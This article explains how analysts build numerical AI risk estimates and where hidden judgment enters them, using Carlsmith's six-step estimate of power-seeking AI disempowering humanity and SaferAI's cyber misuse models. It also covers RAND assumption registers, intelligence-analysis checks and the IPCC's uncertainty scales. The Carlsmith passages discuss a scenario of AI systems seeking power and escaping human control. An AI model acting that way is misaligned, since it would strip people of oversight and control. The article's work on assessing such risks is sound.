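# How to Find the Judgment Inside Quantitative AI Risk Models: Review Methods and What They Have Revealed

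## How an AI risk number is built, and where judgment enters it

An AI risk model uses explicit steps or variables, and rules for combining them, to produce a numerical estimate of the likelihood or size of a harm from AI. The estimate can be a probability of catastrophe or an expected yearly damage in dollars. Forecasts of when AI systems will reach some dangerous ability are closely related, because many risk models need such a date as an input.

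AI risk numbers are built with a technique that predates them. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which split a reactor accident into smaller events, gave each a probability and combined them into a probability for the whole accident. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) treats this method as a pattern for AI, but one that fits awkwardly. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor fails, whereas nobody has a full list of failures for a general-purpose AI system, because it operates in open-ended settings. There is demand for numbers despite this difficulty. Developers who sign the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act commit to modeling systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, a term the code does not define.

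Risk here means the probability of a harm combined with its severity. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) takes this definition from international safety standards. To model a risk, an analyst first builds a scenario, which is a causal path from the source of danger to the harm, and then estimates how likely that path is and how severe the harm would be. Data on harms caused by AI are scarce, so both steps rely heavily on judgment. This is acceptable unless the judgment is hidden, meaning that the analyst made a choice that affects the result but that a reader of the result cannot see.

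### Carlsmith's six steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) estimates the probability that, by 2070, people will build AI systems that seek power in unintended ways and permanently lose control of them. Joseph Carlsmith wrote it while he was a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization. He follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. His argument has six steps, and he estimates the probability of each one assuming that all the earlier ones have come true.

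| Step (all by 2070) | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks conferring real power, that make and carry out plans, and that model what gaining power would achieve | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways prove much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
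| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, causing more than $1 trillion of damage between them | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The last column multiplies the probabilities in sequence, because the chance that two things both happen is the chance of the first times the chance of the second if the first has happened. The result is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%. It is easy to forget that each probability after the first assumes the earlier steps have happened. The 40% at step 5, for example, is the chance that AI disempowers humanity if power-seeking AI has already caused a trillion dollars of damage, not the overall chance that it does.

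A product of this kind changes a lot when all its factors shift slightly in the same direction. Raising each of the six by a fifth, with the last capped at 1, gives 0.78, 0.96, 0.48, 0.78, 0.48 and 1, and a product of 13.5%, which is 2.6 times the original. Lowering each by a fifth gives 1.3%. Two people could therefore choose 32% and 48% at step 3, where Carlsmith chose 40%, differ in similar proportion at the other steps, and reach final estimates ten times apart without appearing to disagree seriously at any step.

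In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. The note gives a new total without new factors, so a reader cannot tell which steps he had changed his mind about. Doubling step 3 from 40% to 80% would be enough to explain the increase, as would raising every factor by about 13%. The first change would mean he had come to think safe systems are harder to build, while the second would mean he had become more pessimistic about every step. In November 2025 Carlsmith wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* of a "double-digit" probability that the technology AI companies are building will destroy the future of the human species. That figure has no 2070 deadline and covers more than the six-step route, so it is not directly comparable with his earlier estimates.

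### Attempts, success and harm

A single probability is enough to describe Carlsmith's catastrophe because it can happen only once. Models of recurring harms, such as cyberattacks, usually multiply the frequency of attempts × the chance of success × the harm from each success. Analysts at the nonprofit SaferAI have worked this form out for AI in the most detail. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) splits the frequency into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes in a year, because AI can both draw in new attackers and speed up existing ones. A companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), presents nine such models of cyberattacks. Each produces an expected annual economic damage, which is the average over all possible outcomes weighted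 by their probability.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 50 criminal groups each make four attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $2 million. The expected damage without AI, called the baseline, is 50 × 4 × 0.05 × $2 million, or $20 million a year. Now suppose AI raises the number of groups to 60, the attempts per group to six, the success rate to 8% and the damage per success to $2.5 million. The expected damage rises to $72 million a year, 3.6 times the baseline, although no single factor rose by more than 60%. This increase is the uplift, the extra that AI gives its user compared with working without it.

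If an attack needs several steps in a row, the model calculates its chance of success by multiplying the steps' probabilities, as Carlsmith does. If an attacker can try several independent routes and needs only one to work, the model multiplies the routes' chances of failure and subtracts the result from 1. For example, if two routes work 30% and 20% of the time, the attacker gets in with probability 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44.

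Historical records cover part of the baseline, but no record exists of what criminals will do with an unreleased AI system. The standard way to fill this gap is expert elicitation, a planned procedure for getting numerical estimates, usually with ranges, from people who know the subject. In the version that Murray and colleagues use, each expert reads about past incidents and base rates, then answers a question of this type: if this is the hardest coding task an AI system can solve, how likely is it that a criminal group with full access to the system could develop this kind of malware? The expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two. The experts first answer alone, then discuss their answers as a group and revise them. The analysts combine the revised answers. Studies that use such rounds are called Delphi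 studies.

Estimating the values in a single risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work. In the cyber report, Murray and colleagues used nine human experts for just one of the nine models. To produce estimates at scale, they prompted language models to play cybersecurity specialists. The human experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, varied far more than their estimates of probabilities, as one would expect given that only probabilities are capped at 1.

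When the inputs are ranges, a single multiplication can't show the spread of possible results, so analysts use Monte Carlo simulation. On each run, the computer draws a random value for every input from its range, multiplies the values and stores the result. After thousands of runs, the results form a distribution, from which the analyst can read the average or the level of damage that only one run in twenty exceeds. In the SaferAI version, the computer picks one expert at random for each run and takes all the inputs from that person, so an expert who is pessimistic about every input remains so throughout the run.

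### Where judgment enters

Modelers have to decide what counts as harm before they calculate anything. Carlsmith excludes misuse of AI by people, AI failures that don't involve power-seeking, and everything after 2070. The cyber models measure harm in dollars, so they count an attack on a hospital that kills patients only by its financial cost. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study with 272 experts, covers the next five years and ten areas of harm, including privacy and democratic norms. All three works are about "AI risk", but no method exists for converting between their results.

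Structure is the choice of which events or variables a risk model contains and how they combine. Murray and colleagues count 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and method in their example taxonomies, and the cyber report models nine scenarios. They acknowledge that their selection leans toward attacks that were already common, which seems defensible for a forecast of the next twelve months but much less so for a longer one. They also state openly that the model simplifies by counting any omitted route to success as zero. Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) chose a different variable, measuring how far AI cuts the cost of the most resource-intensive steps of an attack, whereas SaferAI estimates the probability of each step.

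The number of steps in an argument can change the resulting estimate. Someone unwilling to assign any claim more than 90% will give a ten-step argument at most 35%, but could give a three-step version up to 73%. Carlsmith discusses this bias and, as a partial check, restates his case in three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%. The product is 4.6%, close to his original estimate, but he had worked with the six-step version for a long time and tried to keep his figures consistent, so the agreement is weak evidence against the bias. He also warns that a short argument can hide how many things have to go wrong together. Because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true, the six-premise product is a lower bound even for the risk he defined. Critics have proposed quite different structures for the same argument.

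Judgment also enters through the values themselves, which can have very unequal support within one model even though they are all multiplied in the same way. Carlsmith spends dozens of pages on steps 2 to 5. His 65% for step 1 comes from his own forecast of AI progress, which he says is "not discussed in this report", and he tells readers with other forecasts to use their own number. (At 100%, the total becomes 7.9%.) He writes that he hasn't thought very much about the 95% at step 6.

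Modelers must judge how wide each range should be and what shape it should have. When Carlsmith puts low-end and high-end values into his premises, the result ranges from about 1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate varies between 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and what he is thinking about. The shape matters because an expert who says "probably 10 attacks, at least 2, at most 60" has given only three points, and the analyst must choose a curve to fit them. Murray and colleagues use the PERT curve for quantities. Its average is the lowest value plus four times the most likely value plus the highest, all divided by six, which here gives 17 attacks. A triangular curve over the same points has an average of 24, and nothing the expert said favors one curve over the other. SaferAI used one family of curves for all inputs to keep the method simple, and lists others that might suit costs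 better. Its ranges also describe uncertainty about the average case, so they barely reflect rare, enormous losses. Murray and colleagues accept that their totals are probably too low where such losses matter, and advise modeling them separately.

Inputs may also depend on one another. If attacks become more likely to succeed, more people will presumably attempt them, but the SaferAI models don't link the number of attackers to the chance of success. Suppose there are two equally likely futures, one with 100 attempts at a 1% success rate and one with 300 at 3%. Multiplying the averages, 200 and 2%, gives four successful attacks, but the true average is five because the high values occur together. According to Jackson and colleagues, simpler models in cybersecurity often treat their variables as independent or nearly so. Carlsmith says people find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier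 premises have come true, so they treat the later ones as less connected to them than they are. When he drew his six factors at random from ranges, the span of 1% to 40% narrowed a little, because independent draws are seldom all high at once. But someone who underestimated the difficulty at step 3 quite likely made the same mistake at steps 4 and 5, and Carlsmith notes that the sampling misses some correlations of this sort.

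Experts give different answers, and the choice of how to pool them has a large effect on the result. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) includes, for comparison, the answers of 1,321 AI researchers to the same question. Their median is 5% and their mean is 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers range from 0% to 70%, and the high ones pull up the mean but not the median. Both figures accurately summarize what the researchers think, though the mean is more than three times the median. SaferAI gives each of its experts equal weight, which is also a choice; it could, for example, give more weight to people with better forecasting records.

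The last step is to adjust the result after the model has run. Carlsmith reaches 5%, then says he would "probably bump this up a bit", by a percentage point or two, to allow for catastrophes that don't quite fit his premises. He calls this adjustment "especially unprincipled". It raises the estimate by a fifth to two fifths, as much as a substantial change to one of the premises would.

### Visible and hidden judgment

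All of this requires judgment. Even using a value taken directly from the historical record means deciding that the future will resemble the past closely enough. Models differ in how much of that judgment a reader can find and undo.

Carlsmith's extra point or two is a very arbitrary modeling choice, but it does little damage because he gives its size and his reason, so anyone who disagrees can subtract it. He also says he has tried to "hazily incorporate" other doubts into his six probabilities, such as his worries that detailed visions of the future are usually wrong and that his friends and colleagues are people already concerned about AI. Readers can't tell how large this correction is, so they can't remove it. Even so, Carlsmith is unusually candid, since many authors would have made the same correction without mentioning it.

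A judgment can also be visible only to some readers. Anyone who reads SaferAI's methodology can see that it weights experts equally, but a minister who hears only the resulting dollar figure cannot. The framing of a number matters too. On the forum post that carried Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, one commenter read the 5% estimate as roughly 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, and called that "an awful lot of confidence".

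Carlsmith defends publishing numbers this soft because a phrase like "significant risk" leaves people unable to discover whether they disagree. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures from their cyber models for now, but publish them so that experts can locate the particular input they dispute. This is a good defense, but it covers only the choices that are written down. Experts can answer a disputed probability at step 3 with their own estimate, but they have no figure to dispute when a scenario is missing or a curve is unstated.

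The same ingredients go into estimates of very different things. Righetti (2025) and Halstead and Righetti (2025) start with a hypothetical test result, for example that with AI, the share of science undergraduates able to synthesize a pathogen as complex as influenza rises by ten percentage points. They then estimate how much more likely this would make a catastrophe such as an epidemic started by a lone terrorist. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) extends the SaferAI method to biological misuse and includes the conditions under which a developer releases a system in the calculation. The AI 2027 timelines forecast (2025) produces a date, which is the kind of input Carlsmith's first step requires.

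| Model or study | Date | Quantity estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 2021, revised 2022 | Probability of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 |
| AI 2027 timelines forecast | 2025 | Date at which AI systems surpass the best human engineers at the coding work of AI research |
| Righetti | 2025 | Rise in the probability of a biological catastrophe, given a stated test result |
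| Halstead and Righetti | 2025 | Rise in catastrophic cyber risk, given a stated test result |
| Rodriguez and colleagues | 2025 | Reduction in the cost of the main bottlenecks in a cyberattack |
| Murray and colleagues | December 2025 | Expected annual economic damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks, in nine scenarios |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | June 2026 | Probability of each level of harm over five years, for a range of AI risks |
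| *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* | July 2026 | Expected harm from cyber and biological misuse of AI |

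## Listing a model's assumptions and watching for their failure

An assumption register is a maintained list of the assumptions and choices behind a risk model that its estimate does not show. Each entry gives the evidence for the assumption and what would show that it has failed. Military planners and intelligence analysts used similar lists long before anyone modeled AI risk, and most of the experience with them comes from those fields.

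### Assumption-based planning

Analysts at RAND, a nonprofit research organization, developed the method while helping the US Army plan up to 30 years ahead. The Army had been extrapolating current trends into a likely future, which works badly when the future is very uncertain. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) instead start from the existing plan and identify the assumptions it depends on.

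The first step is to find the assumptions. Dewar and colleagues define an assumption as an assertion about the future that underlies an organization's current plans, whether or not it is true. They count even an apparent fact, the number of tanks in the Iraqi army, as an assumption because it rests on indirect measurement. Few organizations write their assumptions down, so planners read the documents, interview the people who wrote them, and ask what would have to be true of the world for each choice in the plan to be right. Some statements don't help, such as an army's promise to train excellent soldiers, because no army would plan the opposite. A preference for attack over defense is more useful because it probably rests on an assumption about the army's future enemies.

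The second step is to identify the assumptions whose failure could damage the plan. In his later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar calls an assumption "load-bearing" if the plan's success depends heavily on it, and vulnerable if future events could overturn it. The Army expected to fight alongside allies and had spent a lot of money preparing to do so, but it could fight alone without changing its doctrine, so that assumption wasn't load-bearing. The assumption that its long-range weapons would work was load-bearing, because the doctrine made little sense without them. To judge vulnerability, planners consider everything that could plausibly happen within the planning period, not only what probably will.

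In the Army study, the RAND team found 23 assumptions underlying a draft doctrine, 15 stated and eight implicit. Dewar and colleagues print nine of the 23 as examples, and concluded in retrospect that only the implicit ones among those nine were arguably important. This is a single case, judged by the people who invented the method, but it is still a reason to be wary of the "assumptions" paragraph in a published model, because authors tend to list the things they have already thought about.

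Next, planners choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly indicate that an assumption is becoming more or less secure. Good signposts are hard to find. The Army team imagined a world in which the United Nations replaced America as the world's policeman, but could not name a single event that would prove this was happening. The oil company Royal Dutch/Shell found a useful signpost when it was considering a gas platform in the North Atlantic that would cost billions of dollars and pay off only if gas prices stayed high. European countries had informally agreed to buy no more than 35% of their gas and oil from the Soviet Union, and prices could collapse if that limit ended. By the time prices fell, it would have been too late to act, so Shell's planners watched Soviet politics instead and listed people who might lead an opening to the West, including Mikhail Gorbachev.

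The last two steps are to prepare shaping actions, which try to control whether the assumption fails, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. In Dewar's example, someone with an unreliable car has a dinner date. Having the car repaired is shaping, while arranging to borrow the neighbor's car is hedging. Shell hedged by cutting the cost of its platform and refusing to pay high prices for other oil companies.

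Nobody can take every such action at once, so Dewar and colleagues give a test for which ones can wait. An action can wait if a signpost will give enough warning to complete it in time. If no warning is likely, it can wait only if people could complete it quickly after the assumption has failed. Under this test, all other actions should start now.

### Questioning assumptions and grading evidence

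American intelligence agencies made more use of structured reasoning methods, including the key assumptions check, after their failures over Iraqi weapons of mass destruction. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a 2016 RAND report by Artner, Girven and Bruce, describes the check as a systematic effort to state and question the assumptions that guide an analyst's reading of the evidence.

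They describe a CIA paper built around such a check. The paper identified four assumptions beneath a judgment that many analysts shared. For each one, it set out the evidence for and against, what information was missing, and what would follow if the assumption was wrong. It also considered whether the assumption had once been true but no longer was. An appendix gave the level of confidence in each assumption, the dissenting views, and an assessment of how much the conclusion depended on it.

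Questioning the assumptions matters more than listing them. Artner and colleagues found that many papers from the National Intelligence Council, which produces assessments on behalf of all the U.S. intelligence agencies, opened with a list of key assumptions but offered no alternative to any of them. Readers of such a paper can see what it assumes but can't tell how its conclusions would change if the assumptions were different.

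Neither method grades the evidence behind a particular number. The philosophers Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz proposed a notation for this in 1990, called NUSAP after its five parts: numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. The pedigree is a set of scores, usually from 0 to 4, for how people arrived at the number. Reviewers may score how directly it measures the quantity of interest, how sound the method was, and whether anyone has checked the result independently. On a common scale for the empirical basis, a large sample of direct measurements scores 4, a small sample 3, modeled or derived data 2, an educated guess 1 and crude speculation 0.

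A number's pedigree is separate from its spread. Suppose one analyst takes a 5% success rate from 10,000 recorded attacks, and another takes 5% from three experts who agree closely. Both numbers have a narrow range and the same effect when multiplied into a risk model, but the first scores 4 for empirical basis and the second scores 1. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses confidence terms for a related purpose.

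### A register for one estimate

The entries below show how these pieces fit together in the previous section's cyberattack example, where expected damage is $72 million a year once criminals have AI. Both the example and the entries are invented. The number in brackets after the evidence is its pedigree score for empirical basis, and "confidence" means confidence that the assumption will hold for the coming year.

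| Assumption | Parameter it feeds | Evidence | Confidence | Owner | Signpost | Expected yearly damage if false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI draws in only ten new criminal groups | Number of groups (60) | Expert estimates (1) | Low | Threat-intelligence analyst | Incident reports name more than ten new groups within six months | $120 million, with 100 groups |
| Defenders work as they do now | Chance of success (8%) | Past success rates, adjusted by experts (2) | Medium | Defense specialist | Large firms halve the time they take to fix known flaws | $45 million, if success falls back to 5% |
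| Criminals have no better AI system than the one the experts considered | Attempts per group (6) and chance of success (8%) | A few capability tests (3) | Low | AI evaluation lead | A freely downloadable system beats it on the same tests | $162 million, at nine attempts and 12% |
| Each successful attack harms one victim | Damage per success ($2.5 million) | A small set of insurance claims (3) | Medium | Loss modeler | One break-in at a software supplier causes losses at more than ten of its customers | $320 million, if one attack a year harms 100 victims |

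The calculation alone shows four numbers without stating any of these four assumptions. The assumption about defenders shows that a hidden judgment can also make an estimate too high. This assumption is common. Jackson and colleagues observe that most current risk models show one likely attack against a fixed defense, although both sides adapt, sometimes within a single attack.

The assumption that each attack harms one victim has some of the best evidence in the table and the largest effect if it is false. The insurance claims could be accurate and still provide little evidence about a rare attack that reaches a hundred companies. A pedigree score grades the evidence for a number, so it can look reassuring even when the number leaves out the most important case.

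Each row of the table covers one assumption, which can affect several parameters. Giving each parameter its own row would hide failures that affect several at once. AI capabilities tend to improve together, as Jackson and colleagues point out, so a system good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. A better AI system would therefore change several parameters, and an analyst who checked them one at a time could underestimate the total change. Each figure in the last column depends on the alternative value chosen for that row, so sensitivity analysis is better for ranking inputs by their influence.

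The test for which actions can wait also applies to risk models. If a developer released a much better system tomorrow, modelers would see the signpost immediately, but the published estimate would stay wrong for the weeks experts need to revise the inputs. As a hedging action, modelers can also ask the experts about a more capable system while they are together for the first round, and keep the answers ready. Modelers usually can't take shaping actions, such as delaying a release or strengthening its safeguards, because those decisions typically belong to the developer.

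Every row needs someone responsible for monitoring it, because the people who build a model are often badly placed to watch for its failure. Dewar and colleagues advise planners to name a suitable organization to monitor each signpost and to make sure it can do so. Although anyone can test a freely downloadable AI system, far fewer people can see how criminals use a commercial one.

### Proposals for AI risk models

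In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) make documentation central to their method. They argue that a safety evaluation depends on assumptions about how an AI system behaves and how well its safeguards work, and that the whole assessment may be invalid if those assumptions fail. Assessors often don't record these assumptions, so outsiders can't tell where a safety claim stops applying.

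The framework adapts methods from nuclear and aerospace engineering. Assessors trace possible paths from an AI system's abilities to harm, then place the likelihood and severity of each in a broad band, such as an order of magnitude. As they work, they record the evidence, assumptions and reasoning behind each estimate in a workbook that combines the results into a report card. Other documents from the same process explain the risk levels, so a reader who doubts a band can examine the rationale for it. Recording the reasons at the time helps because people who reconstruct their reasoning later tend to make it neater than it was.

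Broad bands also help show which assumptions need watching. Suppose one band runs from $10 million to $100 million and the next from $100 million to $1 billion. In the invented example, the $72 million estimate stays in its band if the assumption about defenders fails, but moves up a band if any of the other three fails. An organization with little time could reasonably watch those three first.

A list of assumptions goes out of date unless someone updates it. Drawing on a workshop of 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues propose a system that would track the assumptions behind each parameter, along with the evidence for each assumption and the confidence in it. When new information arrived, the model's maintainers could see which assumptions it had probably overturned. Workshop participants suggested watching threat intelligence reports, incident databases, and logs of how attackers use AI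 systems. Jackson and colleagues think this is more feasible than checking a model's predictions against outcomes, since the catastrophes these models describe have not happened.

The experts disagreed about how often to update a model, but they generally agreed that changes in the evidence should trigger updates and that a fixed schedule alone was not enough. Possible triggers include the release of a significantly more capable AI system, a new type of attack, a new test of capabilities, or the failure of a core assumption. A model revised every January could be badly wrong by March, and in a quiet year the revision would waste time. But a trigger works only if somebody notices the event and reports it. People doing a scheduled review will look for changes even when no one has reported any, so it seems sensible to use both.

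Access is the harder problem, because AI companies hold the usage logs and an outside group that maintains a risk model may have no right to see them. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring depends on who can obtain the information and who has the mandate and resources to act on it. Workshop participants also worried that risk modeling has too few resources to keep up with new risks. A neglected register could do some harm, because people who see a long list of signposts may assume that someone is monitoring it.

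### Assumptions nobody notices

A register contains only the assumptions that somebody thought of, and Dewar and colleagues admit that planners can never know when their list is complete. Their first reply is that the list grows each time the organization plans again, since an important assumption stays on it unless events make it obsolete. This is less reassuring for AI modelers than for an army planning decades ahead, because a model of AI misuse may need replacing before anyone has reviewed it twice. Modelers can at least carry the list over to the next model.

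Dewar and colleagues also say that finding every assumption in one round matters much less than spending time on the worst of those already found. That is good advice about how to use review time, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a missing assumption might be the one that makes the estimate wrong by a factor of ten.

One way to search for hidden assumptions is to bring in outsiders. Dewar recommends showing them the list and telling them that these are all the load-bearing assumptions the planners could think of. People enjoy pointing out omissions, and he reports that planners find some of their most critical hidden assumptions this way. Outsiders may be especially good at spotting assumptions that the planning itself created. For example, a company that responds to a competitor by building a novel factory begins to rely on stable interest rates, which may not have mattered to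 it before. Similarly, risk modelers who choose to multiply averages begin to rely on the inputs being independent.

Another way to find assumptions is to start from the future and work back. For the Army study, RAND asked 16 people (14 finished) to imagine that they had been asleep for 30 years. They could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world before saying what the Army's role now was. The team then compared the questions with the doctrine's assumptions. One question, whether the United States still acted as the world's policeman, exposed an assumption that the Army would keep playing a main part in global stability. The exercise would suit an AI risk model well. Someone who had slept through the next two years might ask whether criminals still carried out their own attacks or left them to AI agents. The modeler would then notice that the model's "number of groups" counts only people.

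Planners can also notice an assumption and then discard it. Dewar and colleagues advise against shortening the list too early. Their example is the disappearance of the Soviet threat in Europe, which once looked unlikely enough to cross off. Planners would have needed to keep an item that most of them thought was a waste of time, and searching harder for assumptions would not have helped.

### Whether the methods improve judgment

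The evidence on whether this method works is thin, and some of it is discouraging. Dewar and colleagues say that no short-term test can prove that a planning method works, and that even watching one plan for years would not prove it without a rival plan for comparison. They suggest asking whether planners find the method useful, and by that measure they call it a success. This is a weak test, because planners can like a method that does not improve their plans.

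Dewar later supported the method with a set of cases. In one, from 2000, RAND's team told a manufacturing company that its plans appeared to rely on the economy continuing to boom. The head of planning was surprised but agreed to consider a downturn. One began before the company had finished doing so. Dewar says a typical application finds one or two hidden assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. These cases are good evidence that the method finds assumptions people had overlooked, but they don't show that anyone made a better decision as a result.

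Intelligence agencies have used structured techniques on a much larger scale, but Artner and colleagues found in 2014 that none of the agencies they asked routinely measured the effect. Their pilot study included 29 CIA papers. Six clearly used a structured technique, and only one was built around an assumptions check. Across all the agencies' papers in the study, those that used a technique generally considered a wider range of outcomes. However, the reviewers could see which papers had used one, they did not measure accuracy, and analysts may choose these techniques for more open-ended questions.

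The controlled experiments they review had mixed results. Formal testing of competing hypotheses clearly improved analysts' accuracy in one of two experiments published in 2000 and had little effect in the other. In a 2004 experiment, a similar technique reduced people's tendency to favor evidence for their existing views, but only among those who were not intelligence professionals. Other studies found that appointing a devil's advocate sometimes made people more confident in the view being challenged. None of these experiments tested an assumptions check or a register, so they are indirect evidence at best.

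The psychologist Philip Tetlock found in two experiments that developing scenarios made people's predictions less accurate. This should worry risk modelers, because assumption-based planning relies on scenarios to generate hedging actions. Defenders of the technique reply that intelligence agencies use scenarios to prepare for several futures, not to predict one. That is a fair defense of hedging, but a risk model's output is a prediction. An analyst who has just imagined in detail how an assumption might fail could easily give that failure too high a probability, so it would be prudent to have different people write the scenarios and estimate the probabilities.

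Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, doubt that an imperfect check must be better than none, and want agencies to test such techniques in rigorous experiments before relying on them. Many of the analysts Artner and colleagues interviewed thought the techniques took too much time, and a register that people fill in only because they have to would take time and add nothing. Registers should at least be easy to test. If the entries and signposts are dated, a reviewer can count the assumptions that failed after a year, then check how many were listed and how many signposts gave warning in time.

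## Recording the evidence behind each judgment: the IPCC's method

An assumption register is less useful when a group of authors has to settle on one word or number after reading hundreds of studies, some of them conflicting. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations set up in 1988 to review climate research for governments, has spent decades on this problem. Its authors form three working groups, covering the physical science, the impacts of climate change and ways to limit it, and produce a full assessment every five to seven years.

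For a long time the IPCC's three working groups described uncertainty in different ways. In the first assessment only the physical scientists used formal terms for it, and for the fourth, in 2007, each group could choose from several approaches, according to *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a book on the IPCC edited by Kari De Pryck and Mike Hulme. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gave all three groups a common method, which they used for the fifth and sixth assessments.

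### Confidence and likelihood

Authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. They also rate the agreement as low, medium or high. Evidence is usually most robust when several independent lines of good research give consistent results. The authors use these two ratings to judge their confidence in the finding as very low, low, medium, high or very high. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, they publish the two ratings without a confidence level.

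Confidence is not a probability, so "high confidence" doesn't stand for 80% or any other figure. For probabilities the authors use a separate likelihood scale:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

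The bands overlap, so an outcome with a 97% probability is both "likely" and "very likely". Mastrandrea and colleagues also treat the edges of the bands as fuzzy. Authors who don't know how likely an outcome is may not call it "about as likely as not" and should instead report the ratings for evidence and agreement. When they have enough information, they should give a range or a full probability distribution instead of these terms.

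The IPCC's likelihood terms work much better for reporting a result than for calculating one. Carlsmith's six probabilities translate into "about as likely as not" four times, "likely" once and "very likely" once. Multiplying the lowest values in the ranges those terms cover gives 0.7%, and multiplying the highest gives 19%, while his own numbers give about 5%. A model built from the words would therefore lose most of the information in his numbers.

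Mastrandrea and colleagues also ask IPCC authors to match the form of a statement to how much they know. If scientists poorly understand the processes behind a quantity, authors give only the ratings. If they know the direction of change but not its size, they state their confidence in the direction. If they know the quantity's order of magnitude, they also state the assumptions it depends on. They should publish the probability of an event only if they have high or very high confidence in that probability.

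Few AI risk numbers would meet this standard. Carlsmith's central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood, so an IPCC author in his position would probably have published the ratings and perhaps an order of magnitude. But Carlsmith gave numbers so that people could find out where they disagreed, which would be harder without them. A modeler can instead publish the number with the ratings beside it. Readers would then see, for example, that a 40% probability is based on limited evidence and low agreement.

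### From studies to a stated likelihood

A traceable account is the written record of how IPCC authors went from the evidence to a stated level of confidence or likelihood. It appears in the chapter text and describes how they evaluated the evidence and the degree of agreement. It can also explain how they reconciled conflicting results and which conditions the finding depends on.

Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that, before anyone writes the account, groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and estimates stay too close to earlier versions. They suggest that each author write down an assessment before the discussion starts, and the experts in Murray and colleagues' cyber models first answer alone for the same reason. They also warn that experts tend to underestimate structural uncertainty, which comes from an incomplete understanding of how a system works. Finally,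 they recommend stating a probability both ways, such as a 10% chance of dying and a 90% chance of surviving, because people react differently to the two. The commenter who restated Carlsmith's 5% as 95% confidence of no disaster made the same conversion.

*Climate Change 2021: The Physical Science Basis*, for example, rates it "virtually certain" that land will keep warming more than the sea, and "likely" that it will warm 1.4 to 1.7 times as much. The second rating is lower because the size of the difference is less certain than its direction.

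The section numbers after the sentence in the summary refer the reader to the supporting chapters. Temperature records show that land has already warmed faster than the ocean. A physical reason is that the ocean can shed extra heat by evaporating water, while drier land has less water to evaporate. Climate models reproduce the pattern. Because these different kinds of evidence agree, the IPCC could state a probability, and it chose the highest band. It didn't need to add a confidence level, because under its rules a stated likelihood already implies high confidence.

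At the meeting where governments approved the summary, Germany's delegation asked why this was not stated as fact, which authors may do when the evidence is overwhelming. According to *Uncertainty*, the authors replied that natural variability can temporarily mask warming in the near term or at low levels of global warming, which explains why the probability was given as 99 percent rather than 100.

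A reader can follow every step of this except the last, because no formula turns robust evidence and high agreement into 99%. Mastrandrea and colleagues acknowledge that authors could assign different confidence levels to the same pair of evidence and agreement ratings. A traceable account makes a judgment much easier to check, but part of the judgment remains unrecorded.

### Review in rounds

Experts from outside the author team comment on the first draft of an IPCC report. Experts and governments both comment on the second, which comes with a draft summary for policymakers. Each chapter has review editors, who did not write it and whose job is to make sure the authors properly consider the comments. Government delegates then approve the summary sentence by sentence, with the authors present to defend the science. After the report is finished, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments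 and the authors' replies. The drafts of the 2021 physical science report received more than 78,000 comments.

This method did not prevent a serious error in the fourth assessment. A 2007 chapter on Asia gave a very high likelihood that Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 if the Earth kept warming at its current rate. The date came from a report by the conservation group WWF, which had taken it from a magazine article. Japan's government asked during the review how certain the claim was. The authors replied that they had made appropriate revisions, but the date stayed in. In January 2010 the IPCC admitted that the estimate was poorly substantiated.

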